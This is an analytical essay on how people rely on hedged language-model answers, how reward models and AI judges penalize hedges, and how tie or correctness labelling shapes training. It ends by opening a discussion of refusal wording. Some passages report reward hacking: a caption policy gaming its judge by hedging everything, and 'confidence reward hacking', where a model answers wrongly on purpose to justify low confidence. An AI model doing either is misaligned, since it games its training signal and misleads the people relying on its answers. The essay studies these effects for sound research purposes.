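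How much people discount a hedge also depends on the language. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) had 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese do a similar trivia task in that language and in English. Models prompted to use markers hedge a lot in Japanese, where 59% of GPT-4o's markers were weak ones such as "I think". This hedging may not protect Japanese readers, because the participants relied more on hedged answers in Japanese than in English. They seem to have treated the hedge as a normal way of talking.

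The same participants relied on strengtheners 78.9% of the time in Japanese and 66.3% in English. To estimate how often a reader would accept a confident error, Rathi and colleagues multiplied these rates by the share of GPT-4o's answers with strengtheners that were wrong. The estimates were 11.7% for Japanese and 7.5% for English. They combine people's choices about geography trivia with a model's errors on exam questions, so they are more useful for comparing languages than for forecasting. Still, the difference between languages means that a label based on how English speakers read "I think" may be wrong for its usual Japanese translation.

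Readers seem to react much less to hedges outside the laboratory. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed 368,644 exchanges in which a real user replied to a checkable chatbot statement. They sorted the replies by whether the user accepted the answer, checked it (for example, "Are you sure?") or challenged it. With topic, length and model held fixed, the ratio of checks to acceptances was 10% higher after answers with uncertain wording than after other answers, and the ratio of challenges to acceptances was 4% higher.

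Those differences are small, and the wording may not have caused them. Models may hedge more on difficult questions, where users would have asked for confirmation anyway. On the other hand, the records leave out what laboratory studies measure most directly, so a user who reads "probably", opens a search engine and then carries on with the conversation counts as having accepted the answer. The wording measure also counts uncertain language anywhere in a response, so it treats a polite "perhaps" in the last line the same as a doubt about the main claim. I expect the true effect to lie between the near-obedience of the Marvin players and the slight shift in these records, but no study here establishes its size.

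People who notice a signal of uncertainty don't always benefit from it. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) describes an experiment in which uncertainty cues on individual tokens made people agree with the AI more often but did not make them better at spotting its errors. Uncertainty cues about the output as a whole lowered people's confidence in their own final answers.

### Does a reward model lose anything by ignoring hedges?

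Readers' reactions to hedges are useful only to the extent that the model hedges wrong answers more often than right ones. If it hedged at random, readers who reacted would waste time checking right answers and would trust wrong answers as much as right ones. So showing that readers react to hedges doesn't answer the objection by itself.

Applying Marvin's scoring to the error rates from *Wrong with Confidence* gives a rough estimate of the benefit. Out of 100 answers, about 56 are right and 44 wrong, so a reader who relies on all of them scores 12. About 17 of the answers have a hedge, and 11 of those are wrong. A reader who looks up the hedged answers and relies on the rest gets 50 right and 33 wrong, and scores 17. If all the wrong answers and no others had hedges, this reader would score 56.

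So this reader gains 5 points out of a possible 44 by using the hedges. Even that small gain depends on the scoring, which deducts nothing for looking things up. If it deducted 0.3 points per search, the 17 searches would cancel the gain. For a casual question about a film, the objection is therefore nearly right, and a reader loses almost nothing by ignoring the hedge. When a wrong answer would be much worse than the trouble of a search, as with a drug interaction, the same weak signal is worth having.

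The objection also depends on the model's present habits staying fixed, but developers use reward models to change them. There is some evidence that these habits can change. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), Tao, Yeh and colleagues used a small model trained on people's ratings of hedges to convert the wording of answers into confidence scores. They then measured how well those scores separated right answers from wrong ones, using AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than chance. With an ordinary prompt, many models scored close to 0.5. When the prompt told the models to hedge if uncertain, Claude Sonnet 4's AUROC on a set of hard factual questions rose from 0.62 to 0.82, but GPT-5's rose only from 0.50 to 0.53.

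Fine-tuning helped too. Tao and colleagues sampled ten answers from a small model, Qwen3-8B, to each of 200 questions and measured how much the answers disagreed. They then trained the model on sentences whose hedging matched the level of disagreement. When the model was given no special prompt, its AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.73 on one benchmark, but only from 0.48 to 0.58 on the other. A refusal counts as zero confidence in these figures, so some of the improvement may come from the model saying "I don't know" more often rather than from better-placed hedges.

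The data best support a modest reply to the objection, that whether a model hedges at all gives readers some usable evidence of whether it is right. The claim that training will make hedges far more useful has less support, since the gains so far are uneven, but it matters more for the choice of label. A reward model trained on ties between hedged and unhedged answers loses the 5 points that current hedges provide. It also doesn't reward the policy for placing its hedges better, which is where the other 39 points would have to come from.

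## Is it a bias when a reward model marks down a hedge?

Most reward models score a hedged answer lower than the same answer without the hedge. Researchers usually call this a bias, which implies some other score would be correct, but they disagree on what that score is. Some think the hedge should make no difference, while others think it should lower the score of a right answer and raise the score of a wrong one.

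### Scores for half a sentence

Zhou and colleagues, who devised the Marvin experiments, published an early measurement in 2024. They had a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project, score replies to questions of the form "What is the capital of X?" The replies used 30 phrasings that language models often produce. Plain phrasings scored 4.03 on average, phrasings with strengtheners 0.82 and phrasings with hedges −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of 5.9 between plain and hedged replies corresponds to a predicted 99.7% chance that a person will prefer the plain one.

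However, each reply was only an opening such as "I think it's" and stopped before naming a city, so the scores don't show how the reward model would treat a hedge on a right or a wrong answer. Doubt also doesn't explain the whole penalty, because strengtheners scored 3.2 points lower than plain phrasing, more than half the drop for hedges. Marvin's players, by contrast, trusted strengtheners about as much as plain openings.

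The team then looked for the source of the penalty in the preference datasets used to train the reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. In direct comparisons, texts with hedges won 9% less often than plain texts and 8% less often than texts with strengtheners. Zhou and colleagues concluded that human annotators are biased against uncertainty, and Ulmer and colleagues inferred much the same from the reward scores.

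The annotators may have been rejecting worse answers. Nobody rewrote these texts to isolate the hedge, so the hedged ones also differ from the others in content. Zhou and colleagues found that language models' answers were right 32% of the time when hedged and 53% of the time when they contained a strengthener. At those rates, a labeller who cares only about which answer is right, and chooses at random when both are right or both wrong, will pick the one with the strengthener over the hedged one about 60% of the time. That is a bigger gap than the one in the annotation data. The counts therefore don't prove that the annotators were biased, though this comparison doesn't prove that they were fair, because the two sets of figures come from very different texts.

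The penalty may well affect what users read, whatever caused it. In the GPT-3 family, the base model and a version fine-tuned on instructions both used more hedges than strengtheners. The version trained on human feedback did the opposite.

### Judges with an answer key

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a benchmark that tests AI judges on complete answers. AI judges are language models that developers prompt to grade responses. A judge usually gives a verdict instead of a score, but developers can use it for many of the same purposes as a reward model.

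The larger part of EMBER starts from 2,000 answers that GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing chatbot gave to factual questions. People had already marked each answer right or wrong. GPT-4o wrote two new versions of each answer, one with a hedge and one with a strengthener. It drew on the 20 most common expressions of each kind, using the more frequent ones more often, and annotators fixed any that sounded unnatural. A judge then saw the question, a reference answer and one version, and decided whether that version was correct.

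Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model, accepted 95.0% of GPT-4's correct answers when they were stated plainly but only 47.8% when they were hedged. The larger Llama-3-70B's acceptance rate dropped only from 94.8% to 91.8%. Size doesn't fully explain the difference, because GPT-4o's rate fell from 92.7% to 73.7%, while GPT-4-turbo's rose slightly.

Hedges mostly made the small judge stricter, and did less to weaken its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Without hedges, it accepted 95% of GPT-4's right answers and 53% of its wrong ones. With hedges, it accepted 48% of the right answers and 13% of the wrong ones, so the gap between the two rates shrank only from 42 percentage points to 35.

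A stricter judge does little harm if it is equally strict with both responses in a comparison. EMBER's other part tests this with 823 instructions, each with one correct and one incorrect response. Llama-3-8B picked the correct response 77.0% of the time when neither had a marker and 78.9% when both had hedges. Its accuracy was 46.8% when only the correct response had a hedge and 94.1% when only the incorrect one did. Llama-3-70B had performed well when it had a reference answer, but here a hedge on the correct response cut its accuracy from 88.5% to 72.0%.

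Marking down hedges can change which model looks better. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, GPT-4o beat the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo in 58.6% of comparisons. Adding hedges to GPT-4o's responses cut its win rate to 22.8%.

Hedges hardly affected human judges. Nine people, three for each version, marked a sample of 100 answers against the reference. They were accurate 87.3% of the time on plain answers, 87.3% with strengtheners and 87.0% with hedges. This shows that people can set a hedge aside when checking an answer against a key, but nobody asked them which version they preferred, so we can't conclude that they would find the hedged and plain versions equally good.

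### A hedged right answer against a plain wrong one

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on four sets of questions, including school maths and academic exams. Each answer had a plain version beginning "The answer is" and a hedged version beginning "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". The reward models had no reference answer.

When both versions gave the same wrong answer, all five reward models tended to score the unhedged one higher. In comparisons between right and wrong answers, adding the hedge to the right answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The table gives the drop for each reward model and the range of results across the four sets of questions.

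| Reward model | Fall in accuracy when the right answer has a hedge | How often a hedged right answer beats a plain wrong one | How often a hedged wrong answer beats a plain wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 9.4 points | 32–46% | 27–39% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 points | 24–32% | 2–10% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 points | 47–63% | 3–24% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 points | 35–78% | 6–63% |
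| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 points | 27–67% | 1–10% |

Accuracy fell least for the oldest of the five models, the same OpenAssistant model that gave hedges −1.86 in the earlier test. This doesn't show robustness, because its accuracy on plain answers was only about 50%, no better than chance, and the hedge lowered it to about 40%. Skywork-Llama-8B, which led a major reward-model leaderboard at the time, lost 27.1 points, so better reward models still penalize hedges.

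The one exception to the preference for plain wrong answers was AllenAI-Llama-8B on a set of questions with especially plausible wrong options, where it scored the hedged wrong answer above the plain one 62.6% of the time.

These hedges were also unusually heavy. "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" expresses doubt twice, and in front of a one-line answer it makes up most of the response, so the effect on longer responses may be smaller. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) took pairs of responses from a dataset of human preferences and had a language model make the better response less assertive and the worse one more assertive. Among reward models, this reversed 6.3% of Skywork-Llama-8B's correct rankings and 20.7% of AllenAI-Llama-8B's. Among AI judges, the figure ranged from 5.9% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 68.4% for Prometheus, a small model trained to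 evaluate responses.

Those figures may be too low. The researchers kept a rewritten pair only if another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, still agreed with the original human preference. This removes pairs in which the rewriting made the better response worse, but also pairs in which the confident tone changed Gemini's judgment. And a less assertive response needn't contain a hedge, since the rewriting may only have removed a word like "undoubtedly". So the 6.3% doesn't contradict the 27.1 points, though it suggests that a few words of tone matter less in a full-length response.

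How much a judge favours confident wording can also depend on the grading procedure. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) made one of two responses sound more confident and measured how far an AI judge's verdicts shifted towards it. The shift was at most 2 percentage points under one procedure and 8 to 14 under another, whose rubric rewarded qualities such as fluency and authority.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) used numbers instead of hedges. They asked for a confidence rating from 0 to 10, then attached a random high rating (7 to 10) to one copy of a response and a random low rating (0 to 3) to another. The reward models favoured the copy with the high rating, whether the benchmark marked the response as the better or the worse of a pair.

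### Three ideas of an unbiased score

The EMBER paper holds that a robust judge's accuracy should not change when epistemic markers appear, because the markers don't affect whether an answer is correct. Zhou, Huang and colleagues similarly class assertiveness, along with attractive formatting, as irrelevant to the task.

Fein and colleagues want an order instead. If C is a right answer, I an incorrect one, U an added expression of uncertainty and r the score, a reward model that can do the task should satisfy

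r(C) ≥ r(C + U) ≥ r(I + U) ≥ r(I).

Under the formula, a right answer scores higher without the hedge, a wrong answer scores higher with it, and any right answer scores at least as high as any wrong one. The signs allow ties, so a reward model that ignored hedges completely could satisfy it. But Fein and colleagues count it as an improvement when hedged wrong answers beat plain wrong ones more often, so they evidently want more than a tie.

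Leng and colleagues want a reward model to favour high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones, and they built a training method on this rule. The rule compares only copies of the same response with different confidence levels, so it doesn't determine whether a hedged right answer should beat a plain wrong one. Because the method relies on preference labels, it rewards high confidence on the response that won its original comparison and low confidence on the one that lost, whether or not either was factually right.

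Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia. One response says Canberra and explains that the city was a compromise between Sydney and Melbourne. The other says only "It's Canberra." Annotators prefer the first because it is more informative. Now take the short response and compare it with a hedged copy:

"It's Canberra."

"I'm not sure, but I think it's Canberra."

The two versions should score the same by EMBER's standard, since both are correct. Fein and colleagues' order ranks the plain version higher because Canberra is the right answer. Leng and colleagues' rule, applied to the label, ranks the hedged version higher because the short response lost its comparison.

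Leng and colleagues presumably wouldn't defend that last result. They want confidence to match quality, and they selected training pairs with a clear difference in score, which should make losing responses worse on average. But a response can lose because it is curt or badly organized. If we replace "lost" with "wrong", their rule gives the same order as Fein and colleagues' on any pair that differs only in confidence. Under EMBER's standard, however, "It's Sydney" and "I'm not sure, but I think it's Sydney" should tie, while under the other two the hedged version should win.

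Two of the measured behaviours are wrong by every standard that applies to them: scoring an unhedged wrong answer above a hedged right one, and scoring it above the same wrong answer with a hedge. The only disagreement is about scoring an unhedged right answer above a hedged right one, which is a bias by EMBER's standard and correct by the other two.

### Correctness or the quality of the whole response?

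Whether a penalty for hedging is a bias depends on whether the score is supposed to measure the correctness of the answer or the quality of the whole response. A teacher marking a geography quiz should give "Canberra" and "Canberra, I think" the same mark, and EMBER's standard suits that case. The other two standards suit the case of a patient choosing between two doctors who are both guessing, where the patient would prefer the one who admits it.

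EMBER's judges graded answers against a reference answer. A hedge gave them no further evidence of correctness, so when Llama-3-8B rejected half of the right answers, it was making mistakes.

The case is less clear for a scorer that has to estimate correctness without an answer key. In the study by Sadi and colleagues, hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones, so a hedge is some evidence of an error. Hedges in the controlled tests were not evidence of an error, because researchers had added them afterwards, but a reward model that reads one response at a time can't detect the difference. A good estimator of correctness would therefore score "I'm not sure, but I think it's Sydney" below "It's Sydney" unless its estimate was already certain, even though this would break all three standards.

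This defence has limits. Suppose that exactly one of two answers is right and that hedges are as common on right and wrong answers as in Sadi and colleagues' study. By Bayes' rule, a hedge on the answer that looks better should reverse the ranking only if the scorer had given that answer less than about a 72% chance of being right. Many maths answers with no working shown may fall below that threshold for a reward model, so some of the reversals that Fein and colleagues found could be reasonable inferences, but not those on questions that a reward model can answer with confidence.

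A hedge also becomes weaker evidence of error once developers train a policy on the score. If hedged answers score lower because they are more often wrong, the policy can raise its score by removing the hedge without fixing the error. Hedges then no longer indicate which answers are doubtful, so the reason for penalizing them disappears.

Since a reward model's scores steer the whole response, quality is the better thing to measure. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which describes how its models should behave, ranks answers in almost the same order as Fein and colleagues. From best to worst, the order is: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. OpenAI adds that this ranking is no reason to avoid expressing uncertainty. Its rule of thumb is that a model should express uncertainty whenever doing so would or should influence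 what the user does, and more explicitly when mistakes could be serious.

The ranking and the advice fit together because the ranking applies to outcomes, and a model has to choose its words before it knows the outcome. Suppose that a plain right answer is worth 1, a hedged right answer 0.9, a hedged wrong answer 0.3 and a plain wrong answer 0. If p is the probability that the answer is right, the plain version is worth p on average and the hedged version is worth

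0.9p + 0.3(1 − p).

Suppose a hedge raises the value of a wrong answer from 0 to 0.3 and lowers the value of a right answer by 0.1. The hedged version is then worth more when the probability that the answer is right is below 75%. If a hedged wrong answer is worth 0.1 instead of 0.3, the threshold falls to 50%, although the ranking of the four outcomes (right or wrong, hedged or not) stays the same. The ranking alone therefore doesn't determine when a model should hedge. Someone also has to decide how much a warning adds to the value of a wrong answer and how much a needless one takes away from the value of a right answer.

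Whatever the exact values, a quality score should favour the plain version of an answer that is very likely right and the hedged version of one that is very likely wrong. Results from Fein and colleagues allow a rough check. They compared plain and hedged versions of right answers, and split the questions by whether a reward model had ranked the plain right answer first or a wrong answer higher. In the second group, hedging should raise the right answer's score, because the reward model rates that answer as inferior.

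On the questions with plausible wrong options, AllenAI-Llama-8B scored the plain version above the hedged one 84.6% of the time when it had ranked the right answer first, but only 23.5% of the time when it hadn't. A drop like this appeared in only one of 16 cases (four newer reward models, each on four sets of questions). In the other 15, the plain version still scored higher at least 78% of the time when the model hadn't ranked the right answer first. Some of those rankings were no doubt close calls, where preferring the plain version might be defensible, but it is hard to believe that nearly all of them were. As measures of whole-response quality, these reward models are biased against hedges.

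Their scores do partly reflect the difference, though. In another test, the team attached "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to right answers and checked whether reward models favoured higher confidence on the questions they could answer correctly. The correlation was 0.35 for Skywork-Llama-8B and 0.27 for AllenAI-Llama-8B, but almost zero for the OpenAssistant model.

It can still be reasonable to penalize hedges. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes a system for training models to caption images, in which an AI judge compares the claims in different captions. A policy could game such a judge by hedging everything, so the researchers added a penalty. A program counts expressions such as "possibly" and "appears", allows a number of them that depends on the caption's length, and multiplies the reward by about 0.905 for each one over the limit, so five too many reduce the reward to 61% of its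 original value.

By EMBER's standard this is a deliberate bias. It makes sense as part of a quality score, because if a caption attaches "possibly" to everything, the reader can't tell which details to doubt. But the allowance depends on the caption's length and not on how clear the image is, so a careful description of a blurred photograph can lose as much reward as an evasive description of a sharp one.

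## What does a reward model learn from pairs that differ only in confidence?

Suppose a developer wants a reward model to stop penalizing hedges and trains it on pairs such as "The combination is safe" and "The combination is probably safe". What the model learns depends on how the developer labels them. The developer could call every pair a tie, always prefer the plain version, always prefer the hedged one, or prefer the plain version when the claim is true and the hedged one when it is false.

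### When a hedge pays

The 75% threshold for hedging in the earlier example is one case of a general rule. If the plain version is better by a when the answer is right, and the hedged version is better by b when it is wrong, then hedging an answer that has probability p of being right pays on average when

b(1 − p) > ap, which means p < b / (a + b).

The threshold depends only on the ratio of b to a. The earlier example, with a = 0.1 and b = 0.3, has the same threshold of 0.75 as a = 1 and b = 3.

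Some training rewards already contain a threshold of this kind. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a quiz rule from Kalai and colleagues that gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, so answering scores better on average than abstaining only when confidence is above t. If we replace abstaining with hedging, t = 0.75 gives a penalty of 3, which is the case of a = 1 and b = 3.

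Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained a model to write an uncertainty marker while it reasons. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, and a wrong answer earned −2 without it and 0 with it. The marker therefore lowers the reward for a right answer by 1.5 points (a) and raises the reward for a wrong answer by 2 (b), so using it raises the expected reward when the answer has less than about a 57% chance of being right.

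### Four labelling rules

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an ideal reward model with unlimited data and capacity. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the preferences, the difference between the scores this reward model gives two responses equals the log-odds that one beats the other. So if the plain version wins a share w of its comparisons with the hedged version, it scores ln(w / (1 − w)) higher.

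The table applies this to the four rules, plus a weighted version of the last one. Positive numbers favour the plain answer and negative numbers the hedged one. The top row is the true difference in quality, 4p − 3 for a = 1 and b = 3. Its scale differs from that of the learned scores, so the signs matter more than the sizes.

| Labelling rule | Answer 95% likely to be right | Answer 60% likely to be right | Reward model can't tell, and 80% of answers are right |
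|---|---|---|---|
| True difference in quality | +0.8 | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| Always tie | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always prefer plain | Rises without limit | Rises without limit | Rises without limit |
| Always prefer hedged | Falls without limit | Falls without limit | Falls without limit |
| Label by correctness | +2.94 | +0.41 | +1.39 |
| Label by correctness, with each wrong answer counted three times | +1.85 | −0.69 | +0.29 |

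When every label favours the same version, the loss keeps falling as the reward gap between the two versions widens, so the gap has no natural stopping point, as the LessWrong post *tie training can make dpo rlhf trained ais generalize better* notes. With balanced ties, the loss is lowest when the gap is zero. Always preferring the hedged version would remove the present penalty on hedges and then keep raising their reward, until "I think Paris is the capital of France" scored well above the plain statement.

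Labelling by correctness is the only one of the four rules that can favour plain answers in one place and hedged answers in another. But it gets the sign wrong for an answer that is 60% likely to be right. The label records which version won, not by how much, so it treats a needless hedge and a missing one as equally bad and puts the threshold at 0.5. If the developer counts each wrong answer k times, the gap becomes

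ln(p / (k(1 − p))),

which is zero at p = k / (k + 1). Setting k to b/a, or 3 in this example, puts the threshold back at 0.75. A developer who uses unweighted labels has therefore chosen a value for b/a, perhaps without noticing.

Labels can also be probabilities. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on pairs in which one response was a copy of the other with its headings, list markers or closing summary deleted. Each label was a probability that the original would win, chosen to raise or lower the feature's score by a set amount. For headings and list markers, all 16 changes went in the intended direction on new responses, but they were between a third and just over half of the intended size. The numbers in the table are therefore better predictions of direction than of size.

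### What a tie label takes away

If g is the gap between the two scores, a tie label pushes it towards zero with a strength of

½ tanh(g / 2),

a formula that Moya and colleagues derive, up to a constant, in their work on choosing ties. For the gap of 5.9 that the OpenAssistant reward model showed between plain and hedged openings, the push is 0.50, almost the maximum. It is 0.23 for a gap of 1 and 0.02 for a gap of 0.1.

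A tie label moves a reward model towards indifference at the same rate whether the model scores "It's Sydney" a point above "I'm not sure, but I think it's Sydney" or a point below. It does this even though the model that preferred the hedged answer was already right. The label therefore removes an existing penalty on hedges, but also any reward for hedging at the right time.

Training data also contain ordinary comparisons, which keep the gap from closing completely. For a simplified class of models, Moya and colleagues proved in their original work on tie training that the weight on the attribute shrinks to at most

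α / (α + (1 − α)v)

of its former size, where α is the share of ordinary pairs and v is how much more the attribute varies in the ties than in the ordinary pairs. With three ordinary pairs to every tie and v = 5, at most 37.5% of the weight remains.

The shrinkage is an improvement only if the pairs meet the condition for a tie label, and hedged pairs don't meet it when a or b is above zero. Moya and colleagues point out that near-ties work about as well as exact ties, but hedged pairs may not be near-ties either. If 75% of answers are right, a = 1 and b = 3, the plain and hedged versions are equally good on average, yet no single pair is a near-tie, because the plain version is better by 1 in three pairs out of four and the hedged version is better by 3 in the fourth.

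Choosing ties by the size of the gap could make things worse if the pool includes hedged copies. The method would pick the pairs where a hedge changes the reward model's score most. That change may reflect a bias or a sound judgement that the answer is doubtful, and we can't tell which from the size of the gap. The method did help on a task where safe responses usually had more emojis in training and fewer in the test: 500 ties chosen this way gave 68.4% accuracy, against 59.3% for 500 random ones.

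Modelling ties differently doesn't help either. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced the Bradley-Terry model with two extensions that give ties their own probability. In translation and summarization, this let them add tied pairs without the performance loss they saw with the standard method. But both extensions make a tie most probable when the two scores are equal, so the scores of the plain and hedged versions still converge.

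### Labelling by correctness without an answer key

The labeller can look up whether an answer is right, but the reward model receives only the prompt and the response. Suppose it can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and 80% of the answers in the training data are right. The plain version then wins 80% of the pairs, and the loss is lowest when the reward model scores plain answers ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39 higher than hedged ones. This penalty on hedging is the same for every answer, including the 20% that are wrong, even though every label on those pairs favoured the hedge.

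This example is a case of a general result in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023). When labels depend on something missing from the reward model's input, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) draws the same connection and adds that later training shifts the policy towards responses with higher Borda scores. With only two versions of an answer, the rule reduces to a majority vote, which ignores how much better one version is than the other. If 70% of answers are right, and a = 1 and b = 3, hedging every answer gains an average of 0.9 from the wrong ones and loses 0.7 from the right ones. But the plain version wins 70% of the pairs, so its reward ends up 0.85 higher.

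Weights can remove the flat penalty. Yamamoto and Kawahara weight opposite labels so that their effects on style cancel. Applying the same idea here would mean counting each wrong answer four times when 80% are right. The overall gap would then be zero, and any remaining gaps would depend on what the reward model can predict about individual answers. If it can predict nothing, the result is the same as with a tie. Yamamoto and Kawahara prove the cancellation only for the start of training, and they assume that the style difference is the same in every pair.

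Rewards based on correctness can work well when there is an answer key, so the difficulty is the lack of one. Guo and colleagues compared each final answer with a reference. After training, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, and the share of wrong answers with an uncertainty marker rose from 38.0% to 58.7%. In another experiment, the model stated a confidence c and received a reward of 2c − c² if it was right and −c² if it was wrong. If p is the probability that the answer is right, the average reward is 2pc − c². This is highest when c equals p, so the model does best by stating its actual chance of being right. The average mismatch between stated confidence and accuracy fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and accuracy barely changed. Without an answer key, a reward model trained on correctness labels has to achieve something similar by judging how likely each answer is to be right.

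Pairs that differ only in confidence also never compare a right answer with a wrong one. Suppose a reward model gives 1 to a plain right answer, 0 to a hedged right answer, 3 to a hedged wrong answer and 0 to a plain wrong answer. These scores match a = 1 and b = 3 exactly, but the hedged wrong answer scores highest. Tan and colleagues call the resulting behaviour confidence reward hacking, in which a model answers wrongly on purpose so that its low confidence is justified. They found that some rewards cause it on practical datasets. Fein and colleagues' ordering rules it out by placing every right answer at or above every wrong one, but a reward model can learn that only from pairs that compare right answers with wrong ones.

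### What the policy does with the gap

The penalty for drifting from the starting model usually depends on the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal solution multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(score/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. For two versions of one answer, this means

new odds of hedging = old odds × e^((score of hedged − score of plain) / β).

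When the gap is zero, the multiplier is 1, so a policy that hedged this answer one time in ten still does so after training. Tie labels alone would therefore preserve the small warning that current hedges give readers, but wouldn't make it more useful. The overall share of hedged answers could still change if training favours answers that the policy rarely hedged before training.

Small differences in reward can greatly change how often a policy hedges. If the hedged version scores 0.2 higher and β is 0.1, the odds of hedging are multiplied by e², or about 7.4, and a policy that hedged 10% of the time now hedges 45% of the time. If the confident version scores 0.2 higher instead, the rate falls from 10% to 1.5%. The pooled gap of ln 4 divides the odds by 4¹⁰, or about a million, so hedges almost disappear in the ideal solution.

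Hedges can also disappear after training on ties. Suppose the reward model neither rewards nor penalizes hedges, but the total reward includes a length penalty of 0.02 per word. "Probably" then loses 0.02 and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" loses 0.14. If the policy started out using either phrase 20% of the time and β, the weight of the drift penalty, is 0.1, the share falls to 17% for "probably" and 6% for the longer phrase. With a weaker drift penalty, β = 0.01, the shares fall to 3% and about one in five million. The length penalty removes hedges from right and wrong answers at the same rate. A reward of 0.2 for hedging a wrong answer would have outweighed it, but training on ties removes that reward. Real length penalties also measurably affect expressed confidence, though the effects depend on more than word count.

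Actual training tends to stop short of the ideal solution. Wang and colleagues ran 54 training runs with their altered reward models at β = 0.005. In theory, for small changes, a feature's frequency should move by 200 (1/β) times its covariance with the change in score. After 200 steps, the fitted multiplier was between 41 and 49. If training at β = 0.1 fell short in the same proportion, the odds of hedging would rise by a factor of about 1.6 instead of 7.4.

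That may be too pessimistic. In longer runs where a feature's score rose, the results looked as if training had added about 0.0065 to β. An increase of that size matters a great deal when β is 0.005 but hardly at all when β is 0.1, where the factor would still be about 6.5. Both figures are extrapolated from runs with much smaller values of β. The direction of the changes was easier to predict. Wang and colleagues correctly predicted the direction of all 20 consistent changes in headings, lists, summaries and lists of resources.

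*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) used a hedging reward of 0.2 with β = 0.1, but it also gave the model 1 for agreeing with a planted wrong answer and up to 0.5 for words that express certainty. The model could therefore earn more reward from those behaviours than from hedging. Sahoo measured the calibration of the probabilities that the model gave to multiple-choice options, not how often it hedged, and the change was not statistically significant. The factor of 7.4, the threshold and the gaps in the table follow from their assumptions, but none of these experiments trained a reward model on plain and hedged copies and then counted the policy's hedges.

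### Does indifference spread to factual qualifiers?

"The drug is safe, but in rare cases it damages the liver" contains a qualifier that a patient needs. The qualifier describes the drug, not the speaker's confidence, so a careful developer would leave it out of the tied pairs. Training on those pairs may still make the reward model less sensitive to it, because ties also affect features that nobody has named, and "in rare cases" may share some of these features with "probably". Both phrases qualify a claim and make an answer sound less firm.

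Suppose a reward model adds 0.4 to the score for any qualifying phrase, and another 0.2 for "in rare cases". Training it to score answers the same with and without "probably" has to reduce the total bonus for that word from 0.4 to 0. Ordinary gradient descent would split the change, lowering the shared weight to 0.2 and giving "probably" its own weight of −0.2. The bonus for "in rare cases" would then drop from 0.6 to 0.4, although none of the training pairs contained that phrase.

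The same arithmetic can also help a patient. If the reward model starts with a shared penalty of 0.4, as its treatment of hedges might suggest, the ties halve that penalty and "in rare cases" scores 0.2 higher than before. The direction of any spread therefore depends on what the reward model had already learned. Real networks may also keep the two phrases separate.

Nobody has yet measured whether changing the labels for hedging also changes how a reward model scores other features, but Wang and colleagues found this kind of effect in experiments with formatting. They changed labels only to target formatting, summaries and lists of resources, yet the altered reward models also scored long responses differently. Forecasts based on the scores of the targeted features explained only 7% of the change in the policy's response length, while forecasts based on the whole change in the reward model's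 scores explained 84%. In two of the eight altered versions, length grew so much that the researchers excluded the results from the main analysis.

Their method would also work for qualifiers, and a developer could use it before training the policy. The developer would sample about 16 responses per prompt from the current policy, score them with the reward models from before and after the ties, and check whether the later model scored responses with "in rare cases" lower relative to other responses to the same prompt. If it did, training would probably lead the policy to start dropping the warning about the liver.

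## Can a refusal be reworded without changing what it does?

A hedge changes how much a reader trusts an answer, while a refusal withholds some or all of the answer. The wording of the refusal may be the reader's only guide to what is missing and where else to look. Rewriting a refusal to make it friendlier can easily change that guidance as well as the tone.

Rewording a refusal can change five things: what the response provides, whether the user learns that the model is withholding something, the reason given for withholding it, the alternative offered, and the tone. The table shows a minimal pair for each, all responding to a user who asks for the largest safe dose of a sleeping pill.

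| What changes | One version | The other version | What the user loses in the second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the response provides | "I won't give a maximum dose. Don't drink alcohol with this drug." | "I won't give a maximum dose." | A safety warning |
| Notice of the gap | "The right dose depends on your age and health. I've left out the maximum." | "The right dose depends on your age and health." | The knowledge that the answer is incomplete |
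| The reason | "I won't say what the maximum dose is." | "I don't know the maximum dose." | The hint that the model has the number |
| The alternative | "I won't give a maximum dose, but a pharmacist can." | "I won't give a maximum dose." | Somewhere to get the answer |
| The tone | "Sorry, I won't give a maximum dose." | "I won't give a maximum dose." | A little courtesy |

These overlap, since mentioning the pharmacist also provides something. Separating them is still useful because an instruction such as "soften this refusal" can change several at once. The earlier rewrite that told the user to follow the label improved the tone and added an alternative, but removed the notice of the gap.

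### "Can't", "won't" and "don't know"

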